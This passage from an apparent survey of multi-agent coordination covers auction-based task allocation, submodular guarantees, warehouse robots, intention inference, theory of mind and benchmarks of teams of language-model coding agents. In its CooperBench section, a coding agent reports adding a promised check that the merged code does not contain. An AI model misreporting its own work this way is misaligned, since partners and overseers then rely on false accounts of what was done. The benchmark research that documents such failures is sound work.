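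The final assignment's total score is at least 50% of the best possible, provided that having other jobs never makes a job more valuable to a robot, a condition called *diminishing marginal gain*. On the cost table, the robots' scores add up to 15, which is 79% of the best possible total of 19. The guarantee applies to scores, not costs. If R2 needed 1,000 minutes for J2 and had to do the last remaining job however long it took, cheapest-first would take 1,007 minutes, while the best plan would still take 11.

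The condition fails in some ordinary cases. Suppose two pods worth 10 each stand next to each other in a corner 9 minutes away. The first adds only 1 to a robot's score, but once the robot is going there anyway, the second adds nearly 10. A robot that considers one pod at a time may lose the first to another robot with a slightly higher bid and never consider the pair. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) addresses this by grouping nearby tasks before the robots bid. In 4,000 simulated worlds, its algorithm reached a median of about 97% of the optimum, compared with 81–84% for the standard bundle algorithm, and needed no more rounds. The gains persisted in tests with 5 to 20 robots and 10 to 50 tasks.

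Satellites that divide observations among themselves have the same difficulty, because the value of one observation depends on what else is scheduled. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) adjusts the bids so that the satellites can still agree. It also found that bidding until the stopping condition was met would leave no time to schedule the observations.

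### Choosing with only part of the picture

The bundle algorithm runs until information about every winning bid has reached all the agents. Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, studied what happens when some information never arrives. In their model, agents choose one after another, each picking the option that adds most to the team's total, given the earlier choices it can see. The total must be *submodular*, meaning that the amount an option adds never grows as the team chooses more.

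If every agent sees all the earlier choices, the team earns at least half of the best possible total. If nobody sees anything, the guarantee falls to $1/n$ for $n$ agents. For example, suppose each of ten robots can go either to a pod that all of them can reach or to a pod that only it can reach, and every pod is worth 1. All ten may go to the shared pod and earn 1 instead of 10. For cases in between, Gharesifard and Smith proved a guarantee of

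$$\frac{1}{n-\omega+2}$$

where $\omega$ is the size of the largest group in which, for every pair, the later agent sees the earlier one's choice. By this formula, removing a single link from a fully informed team lowers the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/3, because the agent who misses out may matter more than all the others combined.

Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, found tighter limits. They looked at the largest group in which nobody sees anyone else's choice. If that group has $\alpha$ members, the guarantee $\gamma$ is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$. The exact result is

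$$\frac{1}{\alpha^*+1} \le \gamma \le \frac{1}{\alpha^*}$$

where $\alpha^*$ is a version of $\alpha$ that can take fractional values. It is the largest total weight the agents can carry if no fully informed group may carry more than 1. For five agents in a ring who share choices only with their neighbors, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\alpha^*$ is 2.5. For a team with only one link missing, it matters which link it is. If the last two agents to choose can't see each other, the guarantee stays at 1/2, and with any other missing link it falls to 1/3.

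In one example, four agents choose among five targets. The best choices earn the team 9, and agents who see all earlier choices earn 8. If agent 2 can't see agent 1's choice and agent 4 can't see agent 3's, agents 1 and 2 choose the same target, as do agents 3 and 4, and the team earns 6.

When a designer can afford only a limited number of links, the best guarantee comes from dividing the agents into groups of equal size, or as close to equal as possible, and sharing everything within each group. (The one exception is a team that is a single link short of full information.) For ten agents, this gives:

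| Arrangement | Links | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 1/10 |
| Five pairs | 5 | 1/6 |
| Groups of four, three and three | 12 | 1/4 |
| Two groups of five | 20 | 1/3 |
| One group | 45 | 1/2 |

Extra links don't always improve the guarantee, which is 1/4 for any number of links from 12 to 19. A designer with 19 links might still use all 19, since the guarantee describes the worst case and a typical team does better. Gharesifard and Smith also tested 50 agents that each chose one of three disks to cover part of a square. Across 100 random patterns of links, the area covered correlated at 0.92 with a simple upper limit calculated from the pattern alone, so the structure of the links seems to matter in ordinary cases too.

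In submodular problems, a central controller can't guarantee much more than agents who choose greedily and see all earlier choices. Those agents are guaranteed at least 50% of the best total, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than $1-1/e$, or about 63%, for every submodular problem unless P = NP. The Hungarian method can find the exact optimum because, in the problem it solves, each robot's cost for a job doesn't depend on what the other robots do, so the costs add up. When the value of one job depends on who does the others, the center has to use approximations or slow searches, as the agents do.

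### Warehouse deliveries

*Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding for Online Pickup and Delivery Tasks* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared central and one-at-a-time assignment in a simulated warehouse. Robots had to pick up and deliver goods without colliding, while new tasks kept arriving. The study is almost a decade old and ran on a laptop, so its computing times are dated, but its comparison of methods is unusually clear.

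In *token passing*, the robots share a block of memory, the token, that holds every robot's planned path and the list of tasks. One robot at a time takes the token, chooses the available task with the nearest pickup point, plans a path that avoids the other robots' paths, and passes the token on. In the version with *task swaps*, a robot can also take another robot's task if it can reach the pickup point first. The robot that loses the task then chooses again. The central method reassigns all free robots at every step with the Hungarian algorithm and plans their paths together.

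The table shows results for 500 tasks. Makespan is in steps, and computing time is in milliseconds per step.

| Robots | New tasks per step | Makespan: token | Makespan: swaps | Makespan: central | Time: token | Time: swaps | Time: central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,198 | 1,182 | 1,143 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 141 |
| 50 | 1 | 597 | 554 | 552 | 3.8 | 128 | 2,198 |
| 50 | 2 | 432 | 383 | 320 | 6.3 | 126 | 1,200 |
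| 50 | 10 | 333 | 319 | 277 | 5.6 | 25 | 1,377 |

With 50 robots and two new tasks per step, central assignment cut the makespan by 26% compared with token passing, but it took about 190 times as long to compute. Ma and colleagues defined real-time use as less than a second of computation per step, and the central method always took longer than that with 50 robots. Most of the extra time probably went into path planning, since assignment takes polynomial time while finding the best collision-free paths for many robots is NP-hard.

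When tasks arrived slowly, swaps brought much of the benefit of the central method. At one new task per step, the 50 robots took 49.1 steps from a task's appearance to finish it with token passing, 30.3 with swaps and 26.6 with the central method, so swaps closed more than four fifths of the gap between token passing and the central method. At ten new tasks per step, the figures were 131.4, 127.0 and 105.1, and swaps closed only about a sixth of the gap.

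This experiment provides little evidence about partial information, because the token shows every robot all the paths and tasks. It compares planning for one robot at a time with planning for all of them together. Ma and colleagues also called their central method a strawman. It planned assignments and paths separately and, unlike the other two methods, came with no proof that it would finish every task on every well-designed floor.

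They also ran all three methods in a larger warehouse, but reported results only for token passing, because the other two were too slow for real-time use with large fleets. Token passing needed 0.09 seconds per step for 100 robots, 0.54 for 200 and 6.1 for 500. The calculations for different robots ran one after another on the same machine. Going from 100 to 200 robots cut the average time to finish a task from 463 steps to 330, but going from 200 to 500 cut it only to 284.

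### Reassigning robots when things change

One swap can lead to others. In an example from Ma and colleagues, robot 1 takes a task from robot 3, robot 2 then takes it from robot 1, and robot 1 moves on to a different task. Swaps can also make the whole plan worse, because each one makes a task start earlier without any check on whether the plan has improved overall. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, the robots would finish two tasks in an average of two steps. A robot that can reach the first task sooner takes it over, which sends the other robot on a long trip to the second and raises the average to three.

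Most methods limit when a robot may switch tasks. In Ma and colleagues' work, a robot must deliver whatever it has picked up. In *Online Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Task Deadlines* (2024), a robot may interrupt its task for a much more urgent one, but the rules ensure that it eventually finishes the first task.

A center can recalculate the whole assignment whenever a task appears, but it first has to learn about the change, and afterward it has to send out new orders. De Weerdt and Clement say that local planning helps agents react quickly to incidents, especially when communication is limited, and that solving smaller pieces in parallel can be faster when the pieces hardly affect each other. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) lists versions of the bundle algorithm that use these ideas. One lets robots update on their own schedules instead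 of waiting for the slowest. Another divides a swarm into geographic clusters, so that each robot bids in a much smaller problem. The clusters are close to the equal groups that Grimsman and colleagues found best, and they have the same weakness, since robots in different clusters can't trade tasks near the border.

When messages are lost, a robot can keep honoring a claim that another robot has given up. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), robots announce when they release a job. The announcement cancels only the matching old claim, so a late message can't erase a stronger bid that another robot has made in the meantime. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) treats the length of a robot's bundle of jobs as another setting to tune. A long bundle lets a robot plan an efficient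 route, but a robot that loses one job must also drop all the later ones, so it has more to undo if it learns of a higher bid too late.

Agents can also avoid negotiating by predicting who will take which job, or they can give a center only the power to veto their actions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, tried the second approach with simulated robot arms controlled by language models. Each arm chooses an action and, as it starts, sends a server a short structured message with the action and any conditions, such as whether other arms must keep clear of an object. The server applies fixed rules to find the largest set of actions that don't conflict, and stops the rest. It doesn't need to interpret the scene or make its own plan. On a sorting task in a confined space,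 the arms succeeded about as often as arms that discussed their plans in ordinary language, with less than a seventieth of the communication. The server prevents collisions but can't find a better division of the work, so if R1 chose J1 in the cost table, the server wouldn't send it to J2 instead.

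## Working out what the other agents intend

Given the costs in the table, R1 should take J2 only if R2 is going to take J1. A dispatcher could assign both jobs, or the robots could settle them by exchanging messages in an auction. Without either, R1 has to rely on *intention inference*, which means estimating another agent's current goal or task from its observed actions. If R2 turns toward J1, it is probably heading there, though it might only be going around an obstacle.

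Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, introduced Bayesian Delegation, a method that assigns probabilities to what the other agents intend. They tested it in simulated kitchens based on the video game Overcooked, where two or three cooks prepare a dish without communicating. For a salad, the cooks must chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on one plate and deliver it. Every cook sees the whole kitchen, so the only thing hidden is what the others are about to do.

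### Bayesian Delegation step by step

At each time step, every cook goes through the same procedure:

1. It lists all the ways to divide the currently possible sub-tasks among the cooks. Two cooks with two sub-tasks have four options, because they can take one each in two ways or work together on either one.
2. It gives each division a prior weight of $\sum 1/V$, where the sum runs over the sub-tasks in that division and $V$ is the estimated time each will take. Quick sub-tasks therefore count for more.
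3. It scores every cook's last move by how well the move fits each sub-task. If a cook is working on sub-task $k$, the probability of action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q_k(s,a)}$. Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is higher the sooner the sub-task can be finished after that action.
4. It multiplies each division's probability by the scores of the moves and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is Bayes' rule.
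5. It picks the most probable division and takes its own sub-task from it.
6. It plans its next move. If the others have different sub-tasks, it predicts their moves as if they expected everyone else to stand still, and plans around them. If a partner shares its sub-task, it imagines a central planner that controls them both, works out that planner's joint plan and carries out its own part.

$\beta$ measures how reliably a cook expects the others to choose good moves. When $\beta$ is zero, the cook expects random moves. Whenever the cooks finish a sub-task or a new one becomes possible, they start over with new priors.

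Each cook forms its beliefs using only the history that everyone has seen, leaving out what it privately knows about its own plans. The cooks' beliefs therefore tend to agree, much as agents get the same answer when they all do the coordinator's calculation from common information. The agreement isn't perfect, because each cook runs its own approximate planner, which is partly random.

Suppose cooks A and B stand in a narrow aisle, with a tomato to the left and a lettuce to the right. Either cook can chop either one in 8 steps, and working together is no faster. The two ways of dividing the work that cover both sub-tasks get a weight of 1/8 + 1/8 each, and the two that put both cooks on the same sub-task get 1/8 each. A then moves left while B stands still.

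For a cook who wants the tomato, moving left wastes no time, standing still wastes one step and moving right wastes two. With $\beta = 1.3$, the value Wang, Wu and colleagues used, the scores are 1, 0.273 and 0.074. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 74.2%, 20.2% and 5.5%. B stands still, which is equally likely whichever sub-task B wants, so it doesn't affect the result.

| Division | Prior | Probability of A's move | Product | Updated probability |
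|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tomato, B lettuce | 33.3% | 74.2% | 0.247 | 62.1% |
| A lettuce, B tomato | 33.3% | 5.5% | 0.018 | 4.6% |
| Both tomato | 16.7% | 74.2% | 0.124 | 31.0% |
| Both lettuce | 16.7% | 5.5% | 0.009 | 2.3% |

B therefore goes for the lettuce. If A keeps moving left and B moves right, the first division rises to 96%.

The calculation can also lead agents to mistake an accident for a plan. The first two divisions start out equally probable, so both cooks might head for the tomato. In this example, each would then assign a 77% probability to the division in which they chop the tomato together, and neither would go for the lettuce.

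### How well the cooks did

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared the method with four simpler kinds of cook, using three recipes in each of three kitchens. "Equal priors" cooks update their beliefs but start by treating every division of the work as equally likely. "Fixed beliefs" cooks start with the sensible priors and never update them. "Divide and conquer" cooks never share a sub-task, and greedy cooks take whatever they can finish soonest. Each run stopped after 100 steps. In the last column, each cook worked with partners of the other four types.

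| Cook | Steps, two cooks | Sub-tasks unfinished, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Steps, unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 2% | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Equal priors | 50.4 | 6% | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 5% | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 39% | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 43% | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two cooks, most of the benefit came from the priors rather than from watching the partner. Cooks who never updated their beliefs were only about 2 steps slower than cooks using Bayesian Delegation, while those who updated from equal priors were 15 steps slower. Updating mattered more with three cooks, and also when making a salad in a kitchen divided by a counter. In that kitchen, neither cook can reach everything, and they have to agree on one of three possible orders of work. Cooks with fixed beliefs sometimes got stuck, each holding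 an ingredient and neither putting theirs down.

Bayesian Delegation's lead almost disappeared with unfamiliar partners, when its cooks finished only half a step sooner than cooks with equal priors. But it still helped weak partners. Two greedy cooks took 71.1 steps, while a greedy cook paired with a Bayesian one took 58.9.

The method's probabilities were fairly close to human judgments. Forty-five people watched short scenes of two cooks and rated how likely each cook was to be doing each sub-task. Their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with Bayesian Delegation's probabilities, compared with 0.69 for both equal priors and fixed beliefs, and 0.17 for greedy cooks. Wang, Wu and colleagues chose $\beta$ to fit data from this same experiment, which may have improved the match slightly.

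The number of ways to divide the work grows exponentially with the number of cooks, just as the number of joint actions does with the number of robots. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes similar growth for programs that infer goals and plans from complex actions. Wang, Wu and colleagues expect larger groups to need hierarchies, norms and conventions as well.

### What I think you think I will do

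Robots in a warehouse don't all see the same things. If robot 3 turns back from aisle 3, robot 2 can't tell whether robot 3 has changed jobs or met a fallen box. To learn from that move, robot 2 needs a belief about what robot 3 has seen. Robot 3's choice may also depend on what it expects robot 2 to do.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) developed the interactive POMDP in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* to model an agent's beliefs about other agents. An ordinary POMDP agent has a belief about the state $s$ of the world. In the interactive version, agent $i$ has a joint belief about the state and a *model* $m$ of the other agent $j$. The model may describe $j$ as following a simple habit, such as choosing every action equally often, or as a rational agent with its own beliefs and rewards.

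After taking action $a_i$ and observing $o_i$, agent $i$ updates its belief as follows:

$$b'(s',m') \propto \sum_{s,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_j)\, O_i(o_i \mid s',a_i,a_j) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s',a_i,a_j)\, P(m' \mid m,a_j,o_j)$$

For each model of $j$, agent $i$ predicts what $j$ did and how the world changed, and checks the prediction against its own observation. The last sum, which has no counterpart in an ordinary POMDP, covers what $j$ may have observed and how $j$ would have changed its beliefs as a result.

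Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the model with a version of the tiger problem in which each agent has its own reward and can also hear doors creak. Opening a door resets the tiger's position, so it makes earlier growls worthless. Suppose an agent has heard two growls from the left and puts 97% on the tiger being there. It then hears a creak, which is a false alarm 10% of the time when the partner only listens. If the agent treats its partner as noise that opens each door 10% of the time, it now puts 70% on a door having opened, and its 97% drops to 64%. (These figures leave out the growl it hears together with the creak.)

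An agent that models its partner as rational can do better. If the partner has just arrived and has heard at most one growl, opening a door would not be worth the risk. The agent can therefore conclude that the creak was a false alarm and keep its belief at 97%.

If the partner reasons the same way about the first agent, the beliefs nest without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a fixed level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the others, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. If an agent considers $M$ models at each level, planning at level $l$ means solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand at level 3 with ten models per level. With unlimited nesting, agents can only approximate the best plan.

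Some versions require less computation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random samples to approximate the best policy at a finite level of nesting. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's behavior with a nested model that assumes every agent sees the full state. The computation needed to solve that model grows only in proportion to the depth of nesting.

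Agents can often stop reasoning about each other after one or two levels with little loss. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) simulates a trading game in which agents did better at level 1 than at level 0 and better again at level 2, but deeper reasoning brought diminishing returns. Bayesian Delegation stops at level 1 when it plans around cooks working on other sub-tasks.

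Reasoning more deeply about a partner can even make coordination worse. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow aisle. A level-0 robot drives straight on, a level-1 robot expects that and gives way, and a level-2 robot expects its partner to give way and drives on. A level-1 robot works well with a level-0 robot, but a level-2 robot and a level-0 robot block each other, and two level-1 robots both give way. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that language model agents also coordinate worse when their depths of reasoning don't fit together. It proposes an agent that estimates its partner's depth from earlier encounters and uses that estimate to predict the partner's actions.

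In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a sender who can communicate only by moving a token on a three-by-three grid. The receiver has to work out from those moves where to put its own token. Many codes would work equally well, so the difficulty is settling on the same one. A sender at level 0 of theory of mind does not model the receiver's reasoning. If a message fails, the sender expects the same wrong response next time, but the receiver has already ruled that response out. Agents at levels 1 and 2 could agree on a code faster, though in some cases lower levels did better.

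### Partners who have never met

*Ad hoc teamwork* means working with outsiders, like the operator from another team in the two lights puzzle. In *zero-shot coordination*, separately developed agents must work together from their first meeting. Agents trained only with copies of themselves are usually bad at this, because each training run produces its own arbitrary habits.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of a game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it well with unknown partners. The models could revise their programs, but could test them only by running them in the game, without access to programs from other runs. The finished programs played without further help from a model. The table gives scores on two layouts of Overcooked V2, a harder successor to earlier Overcooked tests. In the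 second layout, partners have to form a convention while they play.

| Method | Layout 1: own partner | Layout 1: partner from another run | Layout 2: own partner | Layout 2: partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with copies | 154 | −55 | 194 | −30 |
| Training with a varied population | 64 | 46 | 95 | 23 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 | 214 | 177 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 134 | 231 | 218 |

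Programs by different models also worked well together. Memorized solutions probably don't explain this, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the benchmark's six layouts, and the models' programs also coordinated on two new layouts. Some programs signal their intended actions, detect when a partner departs from an established habit, and switch to a new habit. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its program against.

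Older models did much worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in simple games. In one game, the agents deadlocked because each waited for the other to step onto a fragile bridge first. Chirra and colleagues used stronger models and let them revise their programs. In those tests too, weaker models scored lower, and revision seemed essential for consistently good results.

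### Agreeing without inference

Agents that share a convention, such as keeping right, have less to infer. Chirra and colleagues tested written conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Many human players interpret these hints using a shared set of conventions. A bot that follows these conventions scores 21.1 out of 25 when it plays with itself. Programs written by language models that had not received the conventions scored between 7.4 and 14.9 with this bot, depending on the model. When the models received the conventions in writing, their programs scored between 18.2 and 20.3.

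A convention helps an agent only if its partners follow it. When the partners were bots trained on records of human games, the written conventions slightly improved the programs written by both OpenAI models but slightly worsened those written by both Claude models.

Without a convention, agents may still be able to use a *focal point*, an option that stands out so much that each expects the others to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other at a station may both go to the information desk, even though they never agreed to meet there. The economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in 1960.

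In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) suggest that focal points may help language models divide up goals. In their simulation, two to six robots had to reach as many goals as there were robots on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles. An independent copy of the same language model made each robot's choices. Each copy received the full map and a table of distances, then ranked the goals. The robots exchanged these rankings once. If several robots chose the same goal, each separately named the robot that should keep it.

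In one example, R1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both robots prefer G. The makespan, the time until both robots reach their goals, is 8 steps if R1 takes G and 5 if R2 does, so both should name R2 as the winner. If they named different winners, they waited a step and tried again. After a second disagreement, the simulation chose the winner at random.

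Sinishaw and colleagues ran seven models on 100 maps, five times each. The runs produced 8,511 conflicts. Five of the models agreed on more than 90% of conflicts on the first attempt. The table shows five of the seven and compares their choices with a rule that always gives the goal to the lowest-numbered robot, using the same rankings.

| Model | Agreement at first attempt | Mean makespan, lowest number wins | Mean makespan, models choose |
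|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment had a mean makespan of 13.17, and a greedy program with no language model averaged 16.11. The two Gemma models therefore came close to what central matching could achieve. Much of this came from their rankings. With the ranking from Gemma 4 12B, the lowest-number rule alone closed about 70% of the gap between greedy and optimal, and letting the models choose raised this to 79%. Qwen agreed almost as often as the Gemma models, but its robots had more than twice as many conflicts to settle.

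These conditions made agreement easy. The robots saw the whole map, ran identical models, knew that they did, and had exchanged rankings. The prompts included the payoff of each choice, so the robots mainly had to find the highest number. A short program could do that every time and break ties by robot number. Each robot also had enough information to calculate the best overall assignment on its own. The study shows that copies of a model can often make the same choice from the same facts, but it provides little evidence about robots that see different aisles.

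Whether agents coordinate without being told to also depends heavily on the model. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could leave notes in a store that their partner could read. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 test worlds, while one of Google's Pro models never did. The differences came mainly from whether agents wrote anything in the store, and partly from whether they checked it again after their partner had written.

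### Two coding agents on one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under much less favorable conditions. Each of its 652 tasks gives two coding agents different features to add to the same program. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. They succeed only if their changes can be merged and the result passes the tests for both features.

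Two agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that did both jobs. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but did not significantly raise success for any of them. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

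Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures and attributed 42% to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken or uncheckable commitments, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

In a typical failure of expectation, both agents announced their plans clearly, but one then worked as if the other's code would not exist. It had been told the other agent's plan, which is what intention inference is meant to work out, but didn't use it to predict what the merged program would contain. In a failure of commitment, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner had relied on the promise and couldn't verify it because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code.

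Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training may contribute to these failures by teaching models to distrust claims they can't check. That makes sense with users who may be trying to mislead them, but a partner working on a separate copy has to accept some claims without checking them. The hypothesis doesn't explain why agents break their own promises.

Successful pairs tended to replace vague intentions with specific agreements. They confirmed who would do what, or assigned each other exact ranges of lines. Sometimes one agent offered two complete plans and the other picked one, so neither had to guess what the other would do.

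Newer models have narrowed the gap. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reported that with GPT-5.5, two equal partners succeeded on 51% of tasks and a single agent on 56%. The partners could now fetch each other's code through git, a version control system, so the better model may not account for the whole improvement. A team in which one agent led and merged the work did best, at 61%. This team also had a shared task list and scratchpad, and both helped. On a sample of 50 tasks, it passed 31 with both, 20 of 48 without the task list, and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad.

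Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, turned agreements between agents into rules that the software enforces, such as requiring another agent to review any change to a shared interface. On 47 CooperBench tasks where all the setups used the same model, two agents with such rules succeeded on 28 and a single agent on 26, while two agents without them did worse than the single agent. The two-task lead could easily be chance, but the rules did remove the usual disadvantage of working as a pair.

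## Duplicated work, conflicts and waiting

Pairs of coding agents did best when they settled exactly who would do what. Agents that settle nothing can end up doing the same job while another job goes undone. In the simplest version of this problem, $n$ agents face $n$ equally good jobs, and each agent picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. One agent misses a given job with probability $1-1/n$, so all $n$ agents miss it with probability $(1-1/n)^n$. The expected share of jobs that at least one agent picks is therefore

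$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

That comes to 75% for two agents, 67% for five and 65% for ten. For large teams it approaches $1-1/e$, or about 63%.

The same calculation appears in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, where $N$ customers choose among $N$ restaurants each day and each restaurant can serve only one of them. *Phase transition in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem* (Sinha and Chakrabarti, 2019) also gives the result for $\lambda$ customers per restaurant, where the share of restaurants that get a customer approaches $1-e^{-\lambda}$. Two agents per job would cover 86% of the jobs and three would cover 95%, so adding agents is an inefficient substitute for dividing the work.

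Shared preferences lower coverage further. *Econophysics* (2009) calculates that it drops below 60% if customers favor restaurants in proportion to their rank. If all customers have the same favorite and always go there, coverage is $1/n$, or 20% for five customers. Copies of one language model could come close to this, because they may all rank the same job first.

Agents can do better by learning from collisions, but it takes time. Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti (2023), in *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*, simulated customers who know only how many people came to their own restaurant the day before. If a customer from a crowd of $k$ goes back with probability $1/k$ and otherwise tries another restaurant at random, coverage rises to about 80% within ten days and stays there. If whoever got the meal always goes back, coverage eventually reaches 100%,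 but only after about $2.7N$ days, where $N$ is the number of restaurants. With 100 restaurants that is about 270 days, whereas a dispatcher could fill them all on the first day. Most of the 270 days are spent filling the last few places. When one restaurant is still empty, the one customer without a meal goes elsewhere only half the time and then has a 1 in 99 chance of finding it, so filling it takes 198 days on average.

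### Claims, locks and fixed roles

Fixed roles also bring coverage to 100% immediately. But somebody has to know the jobs in advance, and an agent that finishes early can't take over work from one that is struggling.

Agents can instead claim jobs as they go, announcing each one before starting it. This takes one message per job and brings coverage close to 100%, but two agents may still start the same job if each claims it before hearing from the other.

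A *lock* prevents this by letting only one agent at a time change the list of jobs. Every job then gets exactly one agent, but the agents may have to queue. Suppose an agent holds the lock for one minute while it chooses a job, then works on the job for two minutes. An agent working alone finishes one job every three minutes. A team of any size can finish at most one job a minute, because each job locks the list for a minute. Three agents would reach that rate if they never had to wait, so twenty agents can't get more done than those three.

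### Amdahl's law

Agents may also have to wait because one piece of work depends on another. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described how this limits the benefit of extra processors, and the same argument applies to agents. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel, while the rest has to happen one step at a time. If one agent needs one unit of time, $n$ agents still need $1-p$ for the serial part and at least $p/n$ for the parallel part. The most they can speed up the work is

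$$S(n)=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}$$

| Share that can run in parallel | 2 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula leaves out coordination overhead. Suppose every pair of agents must communicate, and each pair adds 1% of the time a single agent would need for the whole job. Five agents form 10 pairs, which lowers their best speedup on 90% parallel work from 3.6 to 2.6. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and take about twice as long as one agent alone. If the twenty communicated only with a separate coordinator, and each link added the same 1%, their speedup would be 2.9.

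### Twenty subtasks and up to five agents

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured these losses in teams of coding agents. They used three small projects: a library of math functions, a pipeline for sales data and a program for drawing vector graphics. Each had 20 subtasks, each a Python function in its own file, with tests. In the highly parallel version of a project, two subtasks formed a chain, meaning one needed the other, and the remaining 18 were independent. The mixed version had a chain of ten subtasks and the highly serial version a chain of 16. Each team had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and every combination ran five times.

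In one experiment, an ordinary program assigned all the subtasks before the start and gave each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents claimed subtasks themselves and received an updated list of each subtask's status and owner every round.

| Median result | Preassigned subtasks | Self-chosen subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
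| Slowest agent's delay beyond the average, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Growth in token use minus speedup | 0.02 | 1.17 |

A speedup of 0.88 means that the typical self-organizing team took longer than a single agent. This figure probably overstates these teams' speed, because it covers only runs that finished, and only self-organizing teams ran out of time, which led to 91 retries. The agents also reported their own subtasks as complete, and the system didn't independently check that the tests passed.

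With preassigned subtasks, the speedup was about 2.2 in the highly parallel projects. In the highly serial ones, teams were on average only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens. Mieczkowski and colleagues compare these results with Amdahl's law, but the limit it gives is somewhat too low here because it assumes that all other agents are idle during the serial part. In these projects, the others could do the independent subtasks while one agent worked through the chain. If all subtasks took equally long, five agents could reach speedups of 5, 2 and 1.25, from the most parallel projects to the most serial, compared with 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 under Amdahl's law. The teams therefore fell further short of what was possible on the parallel projects than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

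Many of the failed tests came from agents interfering with each other's work. Agents tried to edit the same file at the same time, rewrote files a teammate had already written, and started functions before the ones they depended on were ready. The system locked each file while an agent was changing it, but this didn't stop the next agent from overwriting those changes. In the first round of one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same subtask, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

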